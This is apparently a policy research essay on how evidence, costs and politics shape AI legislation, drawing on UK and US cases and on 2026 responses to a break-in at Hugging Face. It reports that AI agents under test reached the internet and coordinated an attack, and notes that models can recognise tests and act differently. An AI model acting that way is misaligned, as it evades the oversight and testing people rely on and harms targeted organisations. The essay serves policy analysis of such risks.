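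Advocates can also mislead using only true statements. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that vivid stories, such as Adam Raine's, lead people to think such harms are more common than they may be. They still consider such stories relevant to raising AI's political importance, "regardless of how common they may be." Campaigners could defend this by saying that companies pick their best cases too, and that an issue nobody notices gets no law. But a lawmaker has not agreed to be misled, and if she overestimates one harm, she may neglect a more common one.

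The observability condition in Haghtalab and colleagues' earlier paper suggests a practical test. An advocate can ask whether her evidence would still persuade the MP if he knew how she had chosen it. A case she picked because it was typical passes easily, and so does one she picked because it was the worst, if she tells him so. A case fails if it would lose its force once he knew she had passed over 99 milder ones, because she is then relying on his not knowing.

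### When to give a case and a rate together

An advocate can sometimes present a case and a figure together. In a study of US health care costs by the political scientists Levine and Krupnikov, citizens engaged most when a sympathetic story came with a percentage, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Finds People Are More Politically Engaged by Anecdotes, Percent-Based Evidence* (2019). When the goal is to change minds, a figure may be most useful for countering an opponent's story, since a favourable statistic reduced the damage from a hostile anecdote in BR-UK's experiment. An advocate who expects a company to describe how a bill would ruin it should therefore have a figure ready for how many companies the bill would affect.

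Pairing a case with a figure is most useful when the case is typical. The MP can then remember what happened from the case and learn how often it happened from the rate. If the case is unusual, the figure does little to stop it from misleading her, as the example of Jorge's hospital showed. An advocate presenting AISI's tests could give the rate, describe an ordinary one of the ten runs, and mention the open internet access and missing filters. An advocate who describes the most alarming run instead should say that it was the worst.

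Sometimes there is no known rate, as with the Hugging Face break-in. An advocate who uses that case can admit this, then ask the MP to support a law requiring companies to report such incidents, which would help to establish the rate.

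## How much proof should governments need before they act?

An MP might support a law on reporting incidents after hearing about a single break-in, because such a law imposes a fairly small burden. She would probably want much better evidence before voting for one that stops companies from releasing their newest models. How much better depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from failing to act on a real danger, which she can judge without technical training.

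### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call her problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities within months, but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect. Acting early may entrench a useless or even harmful law, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The 2025 edition of the same report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), put the risk of waiting more bluntly, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could "make mitigation impossible".

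The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. This is roughly how Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence published before December 2025.

| Risk | What the evidence showed | What was still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake sexual images | Well-documented cases | How common and severe the harm is |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, and in one competition an agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
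| Biological and chemical weapons | Several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices | How far the difficulty of getting materials still stops people |
| Job losses | No effect on total employment, but some signs of less demand for early-career workers | How large the effect will become |
| Loss of control | Current systems were not capable enough, but were improving in relevant skills | Whether and when they will be capable enough |

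The Hugging Face break-in later provided some evidence on the last risk from outside the laboratory. But it was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

Waiting may not settle the open questions. Companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves, and tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave afterwards. Major laws also take years to pass, so by the time researchers have the evidence, it may be too late for a parliament to act on it.

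### The case for a high standard

The best-known call for strong evidence came from 17 researchers in September 2024, during a fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Their paper, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), argues that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month and wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes such demands and quotes his veto message.

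The argument for a high standard of proof is that laws can also do harm. Lawmakers who misunderstand a risk may burden useful products and fail to address the real danger. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want evidence about remedies as well as risks. This is reasonable, because a real danger doesn't justify a law that fails to reduce it.

Their demand covers only highly committal policy. They also expect much riskier models "in the near future" and want an early warning system as soon as possible. But they don't define "highly committal" or "high", so opponents of almost any AI bill could quote them.

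### What does AI add to existing dangers?

Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what was there before:

marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk in the baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out how to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model makes things worse, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Four of the seven misuse studies examined in the paper contained no evidence of marginal risk. On their own, those four can't show that open models increased the danger, though that doesn't make them wrong.

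The test sometimes works against companies. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little risk, but open image models let people with no skill make fake sexual images of a particular person, which was much harder with Photoshop. The paper counts this as clear, demonstrated harm.

In an article that Casper and colleagues quote, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. This standard would be very hard to meet, because few people measure marginal risks. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools.

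The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk from the models already available. Twenty successive models could each add 5% and pass, and together they would multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. A regulator who compared the twentieth model with a world before modern AI would see the whole increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which of these baselines they use.

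Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that by October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies made some allowance for comparison with competitors' models. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Comparisons with existing technology can work well in other industries. European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. But mature industries have a stable baseline for judging new systems, and AI doesn't, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

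A reader's comment on the forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* gives an extreme example. Suppose each AI developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it by only 2.9 percentage points, so its marginal risk looks small even though the total risk is very high. The comment corrects the post's assumption that each developer's share would be larger, and the correction makes marginal risk look even less suitable as the only test.

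The formula is even harder to apply to loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that these scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense, because they could not happen without AI. The 2024 paper on open models leaves out AI takeover. A legislator who demands proof of marginal risk can therefore get a useful answer about fake images, but not about loss of control, the danger that worries ControlAI.

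### Why a high bar can hide some risks

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, so a government that acts only on strong evidence will keep neglecting the same kinds of risk.

Companies decide what to disclose about their AI systems. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users after its launch in 2023, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Some harms are also hard to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model insulting an ethnic group, but not the subtler associations it makes when describing people from that group.

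People also misjudge the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and engineers discounted safety warnings partly because of that record. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 5% of the time (0.72⁹).

The tobacco industry deliberately used the demand for proof to delay action. In 1965 testimony, one of its defenders urged "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's delay campaign, then broke with the company. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

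This example shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. But the evidence on loss of control of AI is thin. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the people calling for delay turned out to be wrong. To learn how often such people are wrong, a policymaker would need to see the false alarms too.

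### When acting early pays

A simple sum shows what the two sides disagree about. Compared with never acting, a law is worth passing now if:

probability of harm × loss × share averted > cost

Suppose a law costs £1 billion and would avert a quarter of a harm that would cost £200 billion. The law would save £50 billion if the harm was coming, so it is worth passing if the probability of harm is above 1/50, or 2%. A minister who is 95% sure that the harm will never happen should still pass it, because the expected saving is £2.5 billion. By this rule, governments need far less than proof when the possible loss is large and the law is cheap.

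But the other numbers matter as much as the probability. If the law would avert only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%, which supports the demand for evidence about remedies. The calculation also becomes unreliable when the loss is enormous. With a loss of 200,000, the threshold falls to 0.002% and almost any precaution seems worth taking, but nobody can estimate a probability that small for a new kind of disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, call estimates of extreme AI risk meaningless because there are no past data. A government still can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate, because doing nothing is the right choice only if the probability is low or the law wouldn't work.

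The government could also wait and pass the law only if evidence shows that the harm is coming. Waiting avoids an unnecessary law, but it leaves the country unprotected if the evidence comes too late. The choice depends partly on how likely the harm is and how likely clear evidence is to arrive in time.

value of acting now = 50p − 1

value of waiting = q × p × (50 − 1)

If p is 5%, acting now is worth 1.5. The table shows how the value of waiting changes with q, and how high p must be before acting now is better.

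| Chance that evidence arrives in time (q) | Value of waiting if p is 5% | Acting now is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 3.9% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 9.3% |
| 100% | 2.5 | never |

At a 5% probability of harm, the government should wait if the evidence has more than about a 61% chance of arriving in time. This assumes that the evidence is never wrong and that a late law works as well as an early one. The case for acting early is stronger if a late law would prevent less harm, or if parliament can easily repeal a law that proves unnecessary.

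The case for a high standard of proof is strongest for harms that build up gradually, such as job losses, because officials can track the losses and respond. It is weakest where the first clear proof might be a disaster. An open-weight release also leaves little time to respond, because its developer can't take the model back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to approve each such release by comparing it with the last.

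### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that ignorance about AI is a reason to adopt process rules that make companies reveal more.

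The two sides make similar proposals. Bommasani and colleagues want more transparency, and suggest a register of capable models and a system for reporting harms after release. Casper and colleagues propose a longer list of 15 policies, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani also led a 2025 *Science* paper, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents as advice on how policymakers can add to the evidence now.

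In the example, a reporting law that raised q from 50% to 80% would increase the value of waiting from 1.2 to 2.0. If the reporting law cost less than about 0.5, passing it and then waiting would be better than passing the full law at once. But if it raised q only from 10% to 30%, waiting would be worth 0.7, and the government should still act now. Laws that produce evidence are a poor substitute for protection when the evidence will probably come too late even with those laws in place.

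Casper and colleagues may also underestimate the costs. They argue that leading companies have already promised to take the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments, but small developers are less likely to have made such promises. They say little about whether anyone in government would have the time and skill to read the resulting documents. Companies also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which they consider a proper use of evidence.

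In February 2025, they found that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies, and the UK and the US one each. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that places including China, the EU and the US had begun to introduce such measures, but that it was too early to tell how useful they were.

Lawmakers can also agree on a response before the evidence exists. Transformer describes "tripwires", rules that take effect only when a model shows a specified dangerous capability. A company might then have to show that even a determined user could not get dangerous advice from the model. Bommasani and colleagues propose a similar blueprint that matches possible developments to responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and parliament would not have to spend two years drafting a bill after the warning. However, somebody has to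 notice that a model has the dangerous capability, which is harder when models can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

### Enough for what?

Two officials can read a piece of evidence in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose both think a certain harm has a 1% chance of happening. They then learn of an incident that would be three times as likely if the danger were real. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to:

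(0.01 × 3) ÷ (0.01 × 3 + 0.99) = 2.9%

An official who expects no useful evidence in time has a threshold of 2% and should now support the law in the example. A colleague who sees a 50% chance of timely evidence has a threshold of 3.9% and should wait. A third who would act only if the danger were more likely than not would need evidence 33 times as strong.

A single incident can therefore be enough evidence for an official considering a law that imposes little burden, even though one incident doesn't show how often such things happen. Under Casado's test, the official would also ask how much more damage AI agents do than human hackers, who were breaking into companies long before AI.

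A trend line is weaker evidence under a standard like Newsom's, because rising scores aren't evidence of harm. But they can help a government judge how long it can safely wait. If time horizons grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, the slower of the rates discussed earlier, they will be nearly 12 times as long by the end of a two-year legislative process. An official who expects that growth has less reason to rely on evidence arriving before the harm.

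Expert warnings are not observations of harm either, but they can still change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk, especially if the experts would have stayed silent had they seen no danger. An MP should ask them for a probability and their reasons. Two experts who put the chance of a disaster at 3% and 30% will seem to be on opposite sides at a hearing, but both estimates are high enough to justify the law in the example if no better evidence is likely to arrive in time.

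## What turns a persuaded lawmaker into a law?

Evidence can change policy almost by itself when one person has the power to act on it. In 2016, the economist Jonas Hjort and three colleagues studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on what several experiments had found about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Each mayor who came also got a printed summary. According to *How Research Affects Policy*, 32% of municipalities in the control group were using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised a municipality's chance of using them by ten percentage points.

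Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been keener on the idea to begin with. A fair comparison therefore sets all the invited mayors against all the others, then scales up the difference:

effect of attending = gap between invited and uninvited ÷ share of invited who attended

A ten-point effect implies a gap of about 3.8 points (10 × 0.379 ≈ 3.8). About 334 mayors attended, so the session changed policy in roughly 33 municipalities.

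Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. The session might also have reminded mayors that they had a problem with unpaid taxes, but it probably did more than that, because it did not make them more likely to adopt another common policy, financial incentives for paying.

This was an easy case because the letters are cheap and simple, nobody has much reason to lobby against them, and a Brazilian mayor has a lot of personal power over local policy. Even so, the session changed policy in only about one in ten of the municipalities whose mayors attended.

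A law on frontier AI would impose costs on companies that can afford lobbyists, and no experiment shows how much harm it would prevent. Many people must also agree to it. Suppose a bill must pass four votes and has an even chance in each, independently of the others. Its chance of becoming law is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If a briefing raises its chance in one of those votes by ten points, the same increase that changed policy in 33 Brazilian municipalities, its chance of becoming law rises by only 1.25 points, to 7.5%.

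### Staff and time

Before a vote, somebody in the legislature has to read about the problem and draft a bill. In the email experiment by Schiff and Schiff, offices in more professional legislatures engaged more with both stories and expert information. Political scientists usually measure professionalism by combining legislators' pay, staff size and session length, so the result doesn't show whether a state would gain more from hiring staff or from holding longer sessions. Either could plausibly help, since staff can read an email while the legislator is busy, and a longer session leaves time for subjects that aren't urgent.

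Many states make up for missing expertise with a study committee. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But states that set up committees were probably more interested in AI already, so the committees may not have led to the laws.

The committees also often recommended more study. The one in Connecticut proposed a permanent advisory committee, and the one in Vermont recommended no new AI regulations for now. Several had trouble defining AI, which makes AI laws hard to draft.

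### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Even proposals to give government more AI expertise can divide the parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of 129 US state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing government's capacity and expertise in AI.

The parties mostly agreed on the general problem. About 65% of the legislators who responded thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry. Only about 2% of legislators responded to the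 survey, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

Jacobson and colleagues then followed AI laws through three state legislatures to see what set the parties against each other.

| Law | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened records on software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviewed their interview videos | Both parties in favour |
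| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI in hiring report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. One legislator denied that the racial bias existed, and a defence lawyer called it a theoretical problem compared with the unfairness of the bail system. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that whatever people thought about bias, they should be able to see how the software worked. He dropped the requirement for proof, and the bill passed without a vote against it.

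A real case also helped to interest some legislators who had opposed the bill. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over software that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawsuit had nothing to do with bail, but it showed the legislators that the state could get into trouble with software it didn't understand.

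The two Colorado laws are harder to explain. In 2021, insurance companies and civil rights groups took opposite sides, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics testified, all in favour of the limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. The academics may have won over some Republicans. But the second bill also differed from the first in covering government's use of AI rather than private companies', and conservatives may find it easier to restrain government. Nobody can separate these explanations with so few cases, all of them bills that passed.

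In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022 and measured how differently the parties voted. Early AI votes were less partisan than votes on other subjects. By 2022, the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall, although 32 roll calls are a small sample for measuring a trend.

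Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote for bills that protect consumers, for example from discrimination by software. Votes on economic development bills showed no clear party pattern. The fact that many AI laws have had support from both parties therefore does not show that both parties will support regulation.

All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. In a 2025 podcast interview, the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, Parinandi said Democrats had since become more hesitant to regulate because they wanted data centres and investment in their states. If he is right, an AI bill could lose Democratic votes without gaining Republican ones.

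The Idaho case is only partly encouraging for someone worried about frontier models. Legislators from both parties may accept that nobody fully understands how these models work, because the problem is new and isn't associated with either party. But the law they agree on may require only disclosure. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "pseudo-consensus", because one party may support the weak law as a first step and the other to avoid a stronger one.

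### Does Congress follow the public?

Politicians who agree with an advocate may still give their time to subjects their voters care about more. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million tweets about AI from the public with tweets from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019 to find out whether public interest in AI comes before politicians' interest.

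When the public's tweeting rose by one standard deviation in a week, Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets on AI than its usual 6.7, an increase of 22%. Congress's influence on the public was much weaker, at about 2%. The table shows how the public's influence on Congress varied by subject.

| Subject of the tweets | Increase in Congress's tweets | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | Unlikely |
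| Innovation and the economy | 20.2% | Unlikely |
| Ethics and social effects | 13.1% | Yes |
| International competition | 3.7% | Yes |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general but has no special influence on its attention to AI ethics. The second finding is weaker because Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so a real effect would have been hard to detect, and because the difference between 20% and 13% may be chance.

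Over the three years, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's tweets on AI to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6% to about 8%. Members of Congress must have got most of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public, perhaps from academics, campaigners or the press. The "public" here also consisted of people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom probably liked or worked with the technology.

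Direct pressure from constituents has produced some signatures. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent parliamentarians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and a co-author estimate that these brought in five to ten signatories, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails cost the campaign almost nothing, though.

A larger British campaign, on climate change, did end in a law. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in 2005 and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. In all, 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion of support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. But the campaign had two advantages that ControlAI lacked. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and more than 100 organisations backed the campaign.

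CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, but most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If national leaders take opposite sides on AI, state legislators who now cooperate on it may stop.

Parinandi and colleagues found that states were also less likely to adopt AI policy when unemployment or inflation rose. They suggest that lawmakers didn't want voters to think they were neglecting jobs, but the researchers didn't ask any lawmakers.

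### Who gets to see the minister?

Companies have more regular access to ministers than campaigners do. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy. Industry voices in that department's AI meetings outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

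The figures need checking because both assessors have ties to ControlAI. They also leave about 42 of the 314 meetings unexplained. The assessors count 28 non-industry voices at DSIT, and a ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies about 244 industry voices, for a total of 272. The remaining meetings may have fitted neither category.

The official log from DSIT (2026) allows a partial check. It lists 51 meetings about AI in October and November 2025 for Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. By this report's count, 39 were with companies, investors or founders, and 11 were with universities, researchers or non-profits. The log doesn't name the other party in the remaining meeting. The ratio of industry meetings to the others is about 3.5 to 1, or about 5 to 1 if three meetings with academics who have also worked for or founded AI companies count as industry.

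Two months of one minister's diary confirm that industry had far more meetings, and suggest that the exact ratio depends heavily on the period and on who counts as industry. They can't refute a figure for a whole department over more than a year. Industry also doesn't always want the same thing. In the same quarter, the head of the department met Universal Music, Sony Music and Elton John about AI and copyright, an issue on which musicians and AI developers have often opposed each other.

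Twelve of Narayan's 51 meetings were about AI infrastructure, such as data centres and chips, and three were about AI safety. None of those three was with a company.

Earlier figures from other sources also show frequent contact. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024, plus 47 with senior officials. Some of these meetings may have been about subjects other than AI. But in January 2025, the technology secretary met Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft and Google over two days to discuss the government's plan for AI (DSIT, 2025).

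A meeting doesn't prove influence, and ministers who write rules for an industry should talk to it. But a minister may hear about a rule's costs in detail and only occasionally about the harms it might prevent. Parinandi made a similar point about US states in the Niskanen Center interview, saying that lawmakers know roughly what companies want but struggle to find out what the public wants.

Lobbying can also produce regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft Idaho's law. Risk assessment software threatened its members' business because courts could use it to release more defendants without bail. AI safety advocates might find similar allies in industries that AI threatens, though these allies will want laws that protect their own business and may lose interest once they have them.

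### Something the lawmaker can do

The parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez wanted to know what he could do. Officials who believe in a policy also seem to want instructions. In another experiment by Hjort and colleagues, Brazilian officials who came to think a childhood programme was more effective were willing to pay more for practical advice on running one.

The mayors at the convention could send a letter, but an MP asked to "support binding regulation" still has to work out how. She doesn't control the government's bills and may not know how to write one. But she can ask a minister a question or add her name to an amendment that somebody else has drafted.

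In March 2026, ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza and a co-author report that 11 MPs sponsored it. By early May, about 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, but the Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

A request also has to be within the powers of the person hearing it. A state legislator can require companies in her state to report incidents, but she can't negotiate a treaty with China. If an advocate presents a danger that only a treaty could reduce, the legislator may agree and still do nothing.

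### Which risks reach official text

State committees' reports show which risks reach an official document. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the 18 reports with 65 documents in a database of research on AI risk. They counted a risk as present if a report mentioned it at all.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
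| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Of the 18 reports, 16% is three and 5% is one. The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and mass harm, which doesn't match any whole number of reports. Risks from several AI systems acting together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, appeared in 3% of the research documents and none of the state reports.

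The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The database includes documents because they classify AI risks, while many of the committees mainly wanted to know how their state could use AI. A state may also reasonably leave weapons and loss of control to the national government. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, so they could not cover the incidents of 2026.

The witnesses may explain part of the pattern. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. But companies have no obvious reason to prefer discussing fraud and discrimination, each of which appears in nearly half of the reports or more. Those risks have known victims, and states already have laws and agencies to deal with them. No state agency is responsible for an AI system that pursues its own goals, so a committee that took the danger seriously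 would still have had trouble saying who should act.

Risks also get into reports much more easily than into laws. Discrimination appears in 11 of the 18 reports, but the sponsor of Idaho's bill removed the part on discrimination to get the bill passed.

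## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change what governments did?

A disaster can draw a whole legislature's attention to the same problem in the same week, whereas a briefing reaches one lawmaker at a time. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Oil spills and earthquakes are typical examples.

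Attention often fades before anyone passes a law, and John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why. Officials come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public opinion change what is politically possible. These three processes run largely separately. When they come together, they open what Kingdon calls a policy window, which usually closes soon. If the two books are right about AI, an incident will make attention jump, but a law will follow only where a proposal and a willing majority are ready.

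The Hugging Face break-in fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden and seemed unprecedented, and officials and the public learned of it from the same announcements. But it injured nobody, and its scale emerged slowly. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July 2026, but the public didn't learn how many agents had taken part until 26 August.

### What governments were already doing

Some events that look like effects of the Hugging Face break-in came before it. Illinois signed an AI audit law on 6 July, five days before the attack began. At the House roundtable where Representative Crane asked about "our own destruction", members were already worried about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems. According to SecurityWeek, Representative Maxwell Frost said there that he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails in place".

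The best-known British responses also came earlier. On 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, warned of future risks from AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the warning in a question to the government, scheduled for debate in the Lords on 8 January 2026. He was relying on an official's judgement about the future, which no incident yet supported.

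The Commons amendment on emergency shutdowns followed on 18 March. lgonza and a co-author report that Alex Sobel MP drafted it with input from ControlAI, a campaign he supports, and they also credit the campaign with two Lords debates on superintelligence. In Kingdon's terms, the amendment was a proposal waiting for a policy window. It defined an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe large-scale harm to human life. The damage at Hugging Face was far smaller, so the break-in would probably not have triggered the amendment even if it had been law in July.

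By the end of July, the UK had an AI minister who attended cabinet. Ahmed quotes Luciana Berger welcoming this as a sign of the new prime minister's priorities. But the appointment came with a change of prime minister and may have had nothing to do with the break-in. Berger also complained that she had to scroll a long way through the news to find reports of the attack.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The break-in probably did not prompt the investigation, because Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure. Two other reports are consistent with this. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* puts the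 start in the summer, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say only that it was earlier in the year.

It may still have influenced what the FTC looked for. The agency later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The article also reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

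California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI safety laws at about the time Congress returned to the subject in September. One has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so if the break-in helped, it helped proposals that already existed, as Kingdon would expect.

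### What members of Congress cited

The first reactions in Congress came quickly, mostly from Democrats. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents the breach as the reason for the bill. But the sponsors had probably started drafting it before the disclosure, because two days is little time to work out detailed thresholds and fines of up to $20 million a day.

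The bill might not cover the break-in. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing because they were worried that its models had escaped and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time." In an August letter from Representative Casar's office (2026), lawmakers called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. In its answer, OpenAI referred them to a conference talk, a blog post and published reports, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. House Democrats were in the minority and couldn't force the company to say more.

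On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) lists much of what he asked for, including a timeline, the name of every model involved, and explanations of how the agents reached the internet and why OpenAI had continued testing after earlier signs of trouble. He also asked "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" and what would happen if agents hacked into banks and utilities.

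Hawley cited an incident, figures and experts in one letter. He used METR's findings on how many agents had coordinated the attack, and acknowledged the investigation's limited scope. He also wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at "greater than 10%", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in doesn't support that estimate, which concerns a far worse event.

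Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", so he had adopted the view that the company was negligent. MeriTalk notes that METR's independent investigation did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. But OpenAI established this in its own report, so Hawley's accusation does not depend on METR's findings.

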